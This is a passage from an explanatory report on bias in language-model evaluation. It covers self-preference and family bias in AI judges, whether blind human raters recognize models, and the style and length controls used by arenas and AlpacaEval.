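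Tasks with a correct answer allow a stricter test, in which a judge compares its own wrong answer with another model's right one, so every vote for itself is an error. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), eleven judges compared computer programs this way and on average chose their own faulty program between 40% and 68% of the time.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, pointed out a flaw in the test behind those percentages, which uses only questions that the judge got wrong. A judge that cannot solve a problem will often fail to identify the correct solution, whoever wrote it.

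Their remedy is a matched comparison. Say a judge has answered a chemistry question incorrectly, and a reference model has answered it correctly. The researchers record the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer over the right one. They then replace the judge's answer with a wrong answer from a third model and ask again. Writing s for the probability of a vote for the wrong answer, the self-preference on that question is

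Δs = s(own wrong answer) − s(another model's wrong answer)

If the judge is merely confused, both probabilities are high and their difference is close to zero. For open-ended tasks, where no answer is strictly wrong, other models decided which of two answers was worse.

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier lines of research in this way, using 37,448 comparisons. On average, 89.6% of the originally measured self-preference disappeared, though results for individual judges varied widely.

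| Judge and task | Probability of voting for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice questions | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, everyday instructions | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, multiple-choice questions | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

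The last row comes from one of the two news collections that Panickssery and colleagues used. On both, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judged their own weaker summaries more harshly than other models'. The samples were small, between 59 and 173 summaries, and another model, GPT-5, decided which summary was better. Even so, the best-known evidence of self-preference disappeared with the control. The self-preference that remained was concentrated in larger models, which people are most likely to use as judges.

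*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (November 2026) also examined summaries and found no evidence that one AI judge favored its own. The judge's scores for them stayed within 1.5 points of those from three other judges and were lower in three of four conditions. The paper notes that its design could have missed small effects. It did find large disagreements between judges that self-preference could not explain. GPT-4o-mini, for example, favored a Qwen model, rating it about 14 points above the consensus.

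### One answer, eight judges

The models in the study by Roytburg and colleagues are mostly from 2024. The medical study by Ansari and colleagues used newer ones, with a design that keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge. For each of the eight answers to a question, the researchers calculated

D = (average rank from the seven other judges) − (rank from the answer's own author)

Rank 1 is best, so a positive D means that a model ranked its own answer higher than the others did. D averaged 1.22 positions but varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Sol had a D of 2.94, followed by GPT-5.6 Terra with 2.22. Claude Opus 5 had 0.97 and Qwen 3.8 27B had 0.32.

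Simple win rates would have given a quite different picture of self-preference because they don't account for how other judges ranked the same answers. Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals, but the other judges also ranked its answers highly, at about second place on average. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of its rivals, yet it still rated its answers slightly more favorably than the other judges did.

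D can be misleading for models whose answers rank near the bottom. A judge that ranked the answers almost at random would place its own near the middle on average. If the other judges had put that answer last, D would be positive without any favoritism. This could explain the small effects in the two Qwen models, whose answers came seventh and eighth, but it cannot explain the effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. The other judges ranked Sol's answers near the middle, at about 4.7 on average, while Sol ranked them at about 1.7.

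The bias was just as large (1.26 positions) when judges ranked the answers on overall quality alone, so the scoring criteria did not cause it. It was smaller in simulated conversations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions. Ansari and colleagues had not finished a comparison with physicians' ratings, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have been right about its own answers and seven other judges wrong.

Judges also favored models from their own family, placing the two answers from that family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did, though this figure includes each judge's own answer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews further evidence of family bias, including a finding that judges favor models that function similarly to themselves. Barring a model from grading itself would not remove this kind of bias.

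### Preference leakage

A model can also resemble a judge because it was trained on that judge's outputs. When a developer distills a strong model into a new one, the strong model is often also the obvious choice to grade the new one. *Preference Leakage* (2025) tested whether judges favor models distilled from them.

The experiment used three strong models as teachers. Each answered the same set of prompts, and the researchers trained a separate student model on each teacher's answers. The students started as base models, so none already had habits from another teacher. The teachers then judged the students against each other in pairs on two standard sets of prompts.

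Suppose teacher A's student beats teacher B's student in 60% of comparisons when A judges and 45% when B judges. The answers are the same both times, so the 15-point gap must come from the judges. The paper uses such gaps to compute a leakage score for each pair of teachers and finds that judges favored their own students.

Outsiders may find this bias hard to detect, because companies do not always disclose which models' answers they trained on. If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, a Claude judge could favor K3 over equally good rivals. The comparison would still look impartial, because K3 and Claude come from different companies.

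### Does recognition cause the favor?

An AI judge could prefer its own answers for at least two reasons. It might recognize them as its own and favor them for that reason, or it might favor a style that it also happens to write in, no matter who wrote the answer. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) compares the second case to a person who emulates an admired author and would like their own prose because of its style.

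The first evidence that models recognize their own writing came from Panickssery and colleagues, who trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries using examples from 500 articles. Both became more than 90% accurate, and their preference for their own summaries grew roughly in proportion. The researchers also swapped the labels on the summaries. On one of the two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary wrongly marked as theirs, but on the other the labels made no clear difference.

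The strongest evidence that stated authorship affects a judge's scores comes from *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, so the material contained no prose by the models. The same ten then scored the selections for qualities such as originality. The researchers paired selections that a judge had already scored almost equally and labeled them either "your own selection" or "another language model". The label "your own" raised scores by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, but actual authorship had no measurable effect. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, models similarly linked positive words to their own name and company, and when the experimenters assigned them a false identity, the preference moved to that identity.

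A judge that believes an answer is its own will tend to favor it, but in a blind comparison nobody tells the judge who wrote each answer. The evidence that judges form this belief on their own while grading is much weaker.

The judges' self-preference in the story experiment almost disappeared when they saw the selections without labels. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the rest, but nearly every other judge also scored Kimi's selections higher, because they were good. After the researchers adjusted for quality and for how strict each judge was, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the remaining effect was 0.003 points. The paper presents this as evidence against the idea that judges favor what is familiar. That conclusion seems too strong, because every selection used the same prewritten sentences, which left judges with no familiar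 phrasing to favor and little by which to recognize their own selections. The result is therefore what we would expect whether self-preference comes from familiarity or from self-recognition.

The medical comparison is more informative. If favoritism depended on a judge recognizing its own answer, telling the judge which answer was its own should have made the favoritism stronger. When Ansari and colleagues added the names, the favoritism weakened slightly, by 0.09 positions. The recognition theory could still be right if the judges had already recognized their answers, so the names added no information, or if seeing the names made them more careful.

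Differences between judges make the first reply less convincing. The GPT judges favored themselves most in the medical study, but in the attribution experiment GPT-6.1 Sol labeled most texts as OpenAI's, regardless of who wrote them. A judge that attributes nearly everything to its own family has no basis for singling out its own work. The Claude models were the best at attribution, but the two Claude judges favored themselves by less than one position. The two studies used different versions of the models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

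Familiar wording offers a simpler explanation. A model's perplexity on a text measures how unexpected it finds the words. For a text of N tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token after reading those before it,

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N)

A model tends to generate words to which it assigns high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it. Ansari and colleagues cite a finding by Wataoka and colleagues that AI judges rated low-perplexity answers more highly than human raters did. A judge with this bias would favor its own answers, and those of models from the same family or trained on its outputs, without identifying which model wrote them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that a judge's self-preference varies with the style of the answers and with the judge's post-training data, which also fits this explanation.

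Preference may even cause recognition, rather than the reverse. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Davidson and colleagues in which models had to pick out their own answer and chose the one they thought best. If models do this, recognition and preference will be correlated even though recognition doesn't cause preference. Panickssery and colleagues checked that their extra training had not made the models write better summaries, but that check does not rule out a model identifying its own summary by choosing the one it prefers.

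Recognition can therefore produce favoritism, but the experiments that show this gave the judge its belief about who wrote the text, through a label or special training. In ordinary blind judging, a preference for certain wording, shared by the judge and the model it favors, explains the results at least as well. If that preference is the main cause, hiding names more carefully would not reduce the bias, because the judge would still favor the same wording.

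### What it does to a ranking

A panel of judges dilutes the bias of any one member but doesn't always remove its effect on the ranking. In the medical study, each model's average rank combined eight votes, only one of them its own, so GPT-5.6 Sol's high ranking of itself improved its average by about 0.37 positions. Sol came fourth overall with an average rank of 4.30, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 with 4.39. Without the models' votes for themselves, the averages would be about 4.67 for Sol and 4.47 for Sonnet, and the two would trade places. The order of the other six would stay the same.

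## Whether human raters recognize models and vote differently

The direct way to learn whether people recognize models is to show them unnamed answers from several chatbots and ask which chatbot wrote each one. Researchers have often done this with software and AI judges, but hardly ever with people. There seems to be no published figure for how often arena voters can tell which model wrote an answer. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) states that people who use several models for a long time can often tell which one produced a response, but it does not measure this. The available evidence is indirect, and much of it concerns a skill other than recognizing models.

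### Telling AI from human, and one AI from another

Some people are very good at recognizing AI writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks...*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to read articles of under 1,000 words, half by journalists and half by AI models. The freelancers decided whether AI had written each article and explained their decision in a paragraph. Four readers who seldom used language models, or never used them for writing, did little better than guessing. They flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI-written, although they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5.

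Five readers who often used language models for writing flagged 93% of the AI articles and 4% of the human ones. They went on to judge 300 articles in all, without training or feedback, and their majority vote was wrong about one. The AI articles came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, and some had been paraphrased or otherwise changed to fool detectors.

Both answers in an arena vote come from AI, so a voter who wants to recognize a model has to tell it apart from other models. Words such as "crucial" and "testament" helped the frequent users detect AI text because several models overuse them, but for the same reason they are weak evidence of which model wrote a text. Three of the frequent users had no experience with Claude, yet each caught at least 96.7% of its articles, presumably by signs that Claude shares with ChatGPT. A fourth reader new to Claude relied more on typical AI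 vocabulary and did not know which words Claude overuses. That reader caught only 80% of Claude's articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the same batch.

Accuracy also depends on the number of possible answers. A random guess is right half the time when the choice is "human or AI", but only 5% of the time when it is among 20 models. Even an AI detector can be good at the first task and poor at the second. In tests by Desai and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol was about 93% accurate at judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text, but it rarely named the right lab when the text came from a smaller one.

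### Traits that voters can notice

Dunlap and colleagues built VibeCheck, a system that relates noticeable traits of models' answers to real votes. They applied it to Chatbot Arena battles that pitted Meta's Llama 3 70B against either GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4o read samples of paired answers and proposed traits on which they differed, such as a scale from formal to friendly. Two other language models then recorded which answer in each pair ranked higher on each trait. The researchers fitted two logistic regressions to these scores, one to predict which model wrote which answer and one to predict the vote.

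On new battles, the traits identified the model 80% of the time and predicted the vote 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama was friendlier and funnier than its rivals, used more bold and italics, and said less about ethics. It also used "I", "we" and "you" three times as often. Voters tended to prefer answers with humor and emphasis and without ethical commentary.

A person could notice any of these traits, so it is more plausible that voters recognize models than if the only clue were how often a model used "the". But AI judges scored the traits, and the program that identified the models learned from labeled examples. The votes aren't evidence of recognition either, since a voter can enjoy Llama's jokes without knowing that Llama wrote them.

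Voters were unusually well prepared to recognize the models in the blind tests of GPT-4o against GPT-5. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, angry users described at length how warm the old model was and how cold they found the new one. An anonymous developer then built a website where anyone could compare the two models' answers without seeing which model wrote them. According to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT 5 vs GPT 4o*, the developer told both models to write short, unformatted answers "because else its too easy to see which one is which". A slight majority of the users who posted their results preferred GPT-5. But users chose whether to post, so these results may not represent all voters, and a devoted GPT-4o user could still have looked for its warmth and voted for it.

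Surge AI found a slight preference the other way, with its paid evaluators favoring GPT-4o in 48% of conversations, GPT-5 in 43%, and neither in 9%. They rated each model's length, tone, emotional intelligence and other qualities, but Surge's list of questions did not include which model they thought they were talking to. In comments, they mentioned GPT-4o's emoji and flattery, and GPT-5's habit of closing with an offer that begins "If you like, I can". Evaluators who had followed the dispute could have guessed the model from such details, but nobody counted how many did.

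### Guessing who made a code-named model

When developers test unreleased models under code names, users try to guess who made them. Developers usually reveal later which models were theirs, so the guesses can be checked.

In April 2024 a model called gpt2-chatbot appeared in Chatbot Arena. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) guessed that it was a preview of OpenAI's "GPT 4.5". An error message soon showed that it ran on OpenAI's systems, as Willison reported in *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI* (2024). But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience at Harvard that it was not GPT-4.5, according to Quartz. Willison had identified the right company but the wrong version, as AI judges usually do. His guess may have had little to do with style, since text he reproduced from the model mentioned OpenAI and the GPT-4 architecture.

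Users disagreed more about "chocolate", a model that appeared in the arena in early 2025 and was good at drawing pictures in code. TestingCatalog's *Mystery AI models on LM Arena* says the drawings resembled those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and lists guesses that the model was Grok 3, o3 or Opus 3.5. Those three models come from different companies, so at least two of the guesses were wrong.

In March 2026, many people mistook Hunter Alpha, a free model on OpenRouter, for DeepSeek V4. OpenRouter is a service through which developers use many companies' models. RTHK's *Xiaomi admits being behind mystery AI model 'ambush'* (2026) reported that Hunter Alpha was an early build of a model by the phone maker Xiaomi. A former DeepSeek researcher runs Xiaomi's team, according to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4 is revealed to be from Xiaomi*, so the model may have resembled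 DeepSeek's. But people were also expecting a new DeepSeek model, and that alone could have led them to guess DeepSeek V4.

The guessers did better that August with Ox Alpha, another anonymous model on OpenRouter. The most popular theory was that it belonged to the GLM series of the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), by the technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), reports that the theory was based on how the model split text into tokens, its error messages, and some habits in its output. Z.ai confirmed on August 26 that the model was GLM-5.3-Flash, according to ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Confirms Ox Alpha as Its GLM-5.3-Flash Model* (2026).

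In both cases where users named the right company, they had evidence that ordinary voters seldom see, either technical traces or the model's own statements. Four well-publicized cases can't establish a success rate. They may also understate how well voters can recognize familiar models, because nobody has had months of practice with an unreleased one. But these guessers were enthusiasts who had days to compare notes, while a voter usually decides alone and quickly.

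A model can also do well before the public knows who developed it. GeekPark reports that a video generator called HappyHorse reached first place in a video arena in 2026, ahead of models by ByteDance and Kuaishou, days before Alibaba confirmed it was the developer.

### Professional graders

Expert graders might recognize models more easily than casual voters because they spend longer on each answer. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, experienced workers from 44 occupations compared unlabeled documents, spreadsheets and slides (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but didn't change style or content, and they warn that the experts may still have inferred which model produced which work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person,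 and Grok occasionally gave its own name.

*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) took stronger measures than GDPval to prevent recognition. Evaluators graded transcripts labeled only with random codes, and they did not know the study's hypothesis or that the transcripts came in pairs. The researchers also gave all transcripts the same line breaks, punctuation style and headers. This removed the clues that GDPval's graders could have used, but software can still identify a model from its words alone. Only the psychiatrists themselves could report whether they recognized a model that way.

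### How clinical trials test blinding

Medical researchers face the same problem in drug trials. Patients should not know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, but a side effect such as a dry mouth can reveal which one they are taking. As a standard check, researchers ask patients which treatment they think they received and let them answer "don't know".

Bang's index, named after the statistician Heejung Bang, summarizes the replies within one treatment group:

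B = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / (everyone in the group)

It is 1 if everyone guesses right, 0 if right and wrong guesses balance, and −1 if everyone guesses wrong. Suppose 100 raters read answers by Claude and say whether Claude or ChatGPT wrote them. If 50 guess right, 20 guess wrong and 30 do not know,

B = (50 − 20) / 100 = 0.30

With two options, people who guess blindly should be right as often as they are wrong. The 20 wrong guesses therefore suggest about 20 lucky ones, which leaves 30 raters who had some real basis for their choice. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.45, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole result.

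An arena has many more than two models, so a blind guess is less likely to be right. If raters chose among ten models, blind guessers would be wrong nine times for each time they were right. Twenty wrong guesses would then imply only about two lucky ones, and about 48 raters would have had a real basis for naming Claude. A researcher could avoid this adjustment by asking raters which of two named models wrote the answer.

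Each group needs its own index because a combined one would hide any tendency to favor one guess regardless of the text. Raters who attribute everything to ChatGPT would score a perfect 1 on ChatGPT's answers and −1 on everyone else's, without recognizing anything. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a less extreme gap among people who debated an unseen opponent and then said whether it was a human or an AI. They were right about AI opponents roughly three times in four, which gives an index of about 0.5, but right about human opponents only about half the time, which gives an index of about 0.

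Even a high index doesn't prove that raters recognized the model by its style. Patients in a drug trial who recover tend to conclude that they got the drug, and they are often right because the drug works. Raters can reason the same way. Suppose Claude's slides are better than a rival's in 70% of comparisons, and raters believe that Claude makes the best slides. If they guess that Claude made whichever slides they prefer, they will be right 70% of the time, for an index of 0.40. But they guessed only after judging the slides, so the guess could not have affected their votes.

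In a study like GDPval, graders could easily recognize a model and vote differently as a result. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude did especially well on layout and appearance, while more than half of GPT-5's PDFs originally contained stray black squares. The squares might help a grader identify GPT-5, but they are also a good reason to mark the document down.

Trial researchers can reduce the confusion by asking patients to guess their treatment early, before the drug has had time to work. Asking raters to guess before they vote is riskier, since it may make them think about brands they would otherwise have ignored. It is safer to test recognition on pairs of answers that other people have already judged equally good, so that raters can't use quality as a clue.

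### What a name does to a rating

Recognition matters only if it changes the vote. An experimenter can isolate the effect of a name by showing different groups the same texts with correct labels, false labels or none. Haverals and Martin (2025) did this in *The human-authorship halo* with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own versions in 30 of the styles. Then 556 people read pairs of versions, each pairing Queneau in English translation with GPT-4, and chose the version that better matched the intended style.

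| Labels shown to readers | Readers choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

Swapping the labels on unchanged texts raised GPT-4's share by 13.7 percentage points, equivalent to about 97 rating points. Readers also treated the same features as strengths or weaknesses depending on who they thought had written the text. AI judges in the same experiment were more sensitive to the labels, with a swing of 34.3 percentage points.

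However, these labels contrast a named human author with a machine. *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, the earlier experiment with human and AI texts, made a similar contrast. The difference between "Claude" and "ChatGPT" probably matters less to most people, though it may matter a lot to a few.

*Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026) came closer to a contest between AI brands. Participants chose between two fictional models, one with five stars for performance and one with three. In the group that the researchers analyzed, the three-star model also had a better energy label, and 68 of 173 people picked it. Both models were really GPT-4o mini. The people who chose the three-star model reported lower satisfaction (a median of 5.33 against 6.00) and rated quality lower (5.00 against 5.33). The effects were modest, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.27. Because participants chose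 their own model, some of the gap could reflect differences between people who care about energy use and people who don't.

The effect may be smaller still when readers have to guess who wrote an answer. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), participants rated answers by therapists and by AI models. Whether they could tell the two apart did not significantly predict their ratings, but the estimate was imprecise (−0.224, with a standard error of 0.202), so a moderate effect remains possible. Here too, participants were distinguishing humans from AI, not one AI model from another. Showing people the same two chatbot answers under true, swapped and missing brand names would give much stronger evidence, but no such experiment seems to have been published.

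### How much a few loyal voters can change

Suppose 5% of voters recognize a certain model and always vote for it, while the other 95% split evenly between it and an equally good rival. The model's win rate becomes

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525

A win rate of 52.5% adds about 17 rating points, nearly the gap between fourth and tenth place in LMArena's sample from July 2025. Raters who always voted against the model would offset some of this gain. If 3% of raters always voted for it and 2% always voted against it, the win rate would be 50.5%, a gain of about 3 points.

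Leaving out ties, GPT-4o won 52.7% of the conversations in Surge AI's study, almost exactly what a bloc of 5% would produce between two equally good models. There is no evidence that such a bloc existed, and a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in eight if evaluators had no preference. But Surge AI cannot rule the bloc out, because it did not ask evaluators what they had recognized.

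Sincere voters who recognize a model would have a much weaker effect than loyalists. In the Queneau experiment, labels moved choices by about 7 percentage points from the unlabeled result. If recognizing a model had an effect of that size, and 5% of voters recognized it, the model would gain only about 2 rating points. For it to gain 17 points, about 36% of voters would have to recognize it and all lean in its favor.

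## How style moves rankings when nobody recognizes the model

Voters' preference for certain styles, such as long answers, can raise a model's rating even if nobody recognizes the model. Statisticians can try to estimate this effect and subtract it from the ratings.

### False facts in fluent prose

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) tested style preference using only answers written by GPT-4. The model answered 40 general questions in 12 ways, with or without factual errors, in good English or with a learner's mistakes, and in about 100 or 50 words. Because every answer came from GPT-4, brand loyalty cannot explain the results.

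The major errors were obvious. One answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Wu and Aji had 377 crowd workers compare the answers in 5,280 pairs, and 20 experts with at least a master's degree compare 200 of those pairs. They gave each version its own Elo rating, as if it were a separate model.

| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 as judge |
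|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| Correct facts, bad grammar, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |

Crowd workers rated the long false answers 55 points above the short correct ones, which corresponds to winning about 58% of the time. They rated the false answers only 10 points above the ungrammatical ones, practically a tie. The experts rated the false answers well below both the short correct and the ungrammatical ones, although each of their ratings rests on only a few dozen comparisons. GPT-4 rated the short correct answers above the false ones but penalized bad grammar more than major errors.

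The crowd workers' ratings were all fairly close to 1000, which suggests that the workers were indecisive and seldom checked facts. Even when asked to judge accuracy separately, they rated short answers with major errors (955) almost as highly as short correct ones (963). GPT-4 did much better with the separate question and rated the false answers far below the ungrammatical ones.

Some of the preference for longer answers may be reasonable, since a 100-word answer can include information that a 50-word answer has to leave out.

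### How style control works

Visitors to an arena don't compare versions of the same answer that differ only in style, so its operators have to estimate the effect of style from ordinary votes. Li and colleagues introduced style control for this purpose in *Does style matter?*, published in August 2024 by LMSYS, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena. They wanted to know why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low when many users' experience suggested otherwise.

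Their method extends the Bradley–Terry model. In that model, the log-odds of a win, ln(p / (1 − p)), equal the difference between the two models' strengths. Style control adds a term for each style feature:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each z measures how the two answers differ in one feature, either length in tokens or the number of headers, lists or bold passages. Each γ measures how strongly that feature affects votes and is the same for every model. The fitting procedure chooses the strengths and γ values that together make the recorded votes most probable. The style-controlled ranking then uses only the strengths, as if both answers in every battle had the same style.

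The differences are relative. If feature f has the values f_A and f_B in the two answers, the calculation starts from

(f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

Answers of 40 and 20 tokens give a value of 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens give only 0.02, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. LMSYS then rescaled these values so that γ would be comparable across features.

The method can separate length from strength because a model's answers are not always longer than its rival's. If models tend to do better when their answer is the longer one, the calculation attributes that advantage to length.

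Suppose model A wins 55% of its battles against model B, and its greater length contributes 0.125 to the log-odds. For simplicity, let this contribution be the same in every battle. The log-odds of a 55% win rate are ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.201. Subtracting the contribution of length leaves 0.076, and converting back gives

1 / (1 + e^(−0.076)) = 0.519

Without its advantage in length, A would win about 52% of its battles. Its lead over B would shrink from 35 rating points to 13.

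### What changed in the 2024 ranking

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, followed by lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold type (0.019). One unit of the rescaled length difference would raise a model's chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to 56%. The 0.125 in the example corresponds to about half a unit.

When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Answers with many lists presumably tend to be long, so the coefficient for lists picked up some of the effect of length. The same can happen with any feature the calculation omits.

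Style control changed some models' ranks considerably. LMSYS published the results for all prompts and for a subset of hard ones:

| Model | Rank on all prompts, before → after | Rank on hard prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
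| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Several models could share a rank, and the ratings were close together, so a modest change in rating could move a model many places. Even so, the pattern showed that style had raised GPT-4o-mini's ranking and lowered Claude's.

How far style moves a model's ranking depends as much on the model's own habits as on how strongly voters respond to each style feature. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th when LMSYS controlled for length alone, but to 8th when it controlled for formatting alone. Formatting influenced voters less than length did, but Opus probably used so little of it that its ranking suffered more.

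### Tone and emoji

By April 2025, models in the arena had become more emotionally expressive, and the arena's researchers suspected that this also won votes. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended style control to emoji and tone. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the tone of each model's replies on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time. The researchers suggest this comes from prompts such as "Roast me", where the user wants to be insulted.

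The coefficients were much smaller than might be expected from these win rates. Length still had the largest, at 0.238, compared with 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral tone and −0.043 for a negative tone. Emoji had almost no effect (−0.004). The raw win rates probably exaggerate the effect of tone because newer models are more cheerful and better, and because cheerful answers may be longer. Even so, adding tone and emoji to the controls changed the ranking. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

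### What Arena uses by default

Style control now seems to be the default for Arena's chatbot rankings. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site made an exception for its search ranking in August 2025, returning to the ordinary Bradley–Terry calculation because style affected search answers differently. That exception would make little sense unless style control was the default elsewhere. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, but only one version of its web development, image and video rankings.

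The default probably does not control for tone. Chen and colleagues planned to add sentiment control to every category, but the style data that LMArena (2025) released with 140,000 conversations that July cover only token and formatting counts. LMArena also found that the style coefficients had stayed fairly stable over time.

Arena has since used the same technique to correct for other biases. In March 2026, it began turning 10% of ordinary chats, in which the user talks to one model, into battles between two randomly drawn models. Users tended to favor the answer on the left, and also answers from models made by the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. In May 2026, Arena added a term for each bias to its calculation.

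### Length control for an AI judge

A similar correction works for AI judges. AlpacaEval is an automated test in which a judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. The test did not originally control for length because people, like the judge, prefer longer answers. As the test became popular, it became clear that developers could exploit the judge's preference much more than they could exploit people's.

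*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much an instruction about length could change a model's win rate. Against its own standard answers, GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be as detailed as possible. A developer could therefore have raised a model's score substantially by adding one sentence to the prompt, without improving the model.

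To correct for this, they fitted a regression with three parts:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = (model strength) + φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation) + (prompt difficulty)

The effect of a length difference depends on its size relative to the usual spread, and because tanh levels off, very large differences add little more. Unlike the arena's γ, the length coefficient φ is specific to each model. To get the corrected win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted results over all 805 prompts. This estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

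With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rates ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Claude 3 Opus, which wrote shorter answers than the baseline, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. Some open models trained on preference data fell several places, which may mean that their developers had taken advantage of the judge's bias toward longer answers.

The corrected ranking also came closer to the arena's. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings put models in the same order, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. With only 38 models, this improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

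Removing a preference for length brought AlpacaEval closer to human voters, even though they also like longer answers and the arena had not yet introduced style control. This is probably because GPT-4 Turbo, the judge, favored longer answers far more than people did. The higher correlation therefore shows that the corrected judge was more like arena voters, not necessarily that it was better at recognizing correct answers.

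Length control can be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's bad answers down to a few characters and left its good ones unchanged. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that the model would do very well at normal length, which raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length coefficient reduced the gain, but the manipulated model still scored 12.2%.

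### Controlling for loading time

Scale AI's SEAL Showdown ranking controls for length, formatting and how long each answer takes to load. Slower answers won more votes. Scale suggests people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but warns that something else could explain the pattern. The French experiment with stored answers supports the idea that timing itself matters, because the same texts won more often when they appeared gradually.

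The choice of controls had a large effect on Scale's ranking in September 2025:

| Model | No control | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

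GPT-5 Chat replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro at the top of the ranking once Scale corrected for style. The Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most when Scale controlled for length. OpenAI's o3 often answered in plain text, so it gained when Scale controlled for formatting alone, but not when Scale controlled for everything at once.

Models with extended thinking are slower because they reason before answering, and Scale found that this reasoning helped on difficult prompts. If voters preferred some slow answers because the reasoning had improved them, controlling for loading time would remove part of a real advantage.

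### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. In the launch announcement, which Willison reproduces, Meta said that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. That put it in second place. But this version, called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was not the one people could download.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the arena's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta had used the correct name. But Meta had not explained that the score did not apply to the model it was giving away.

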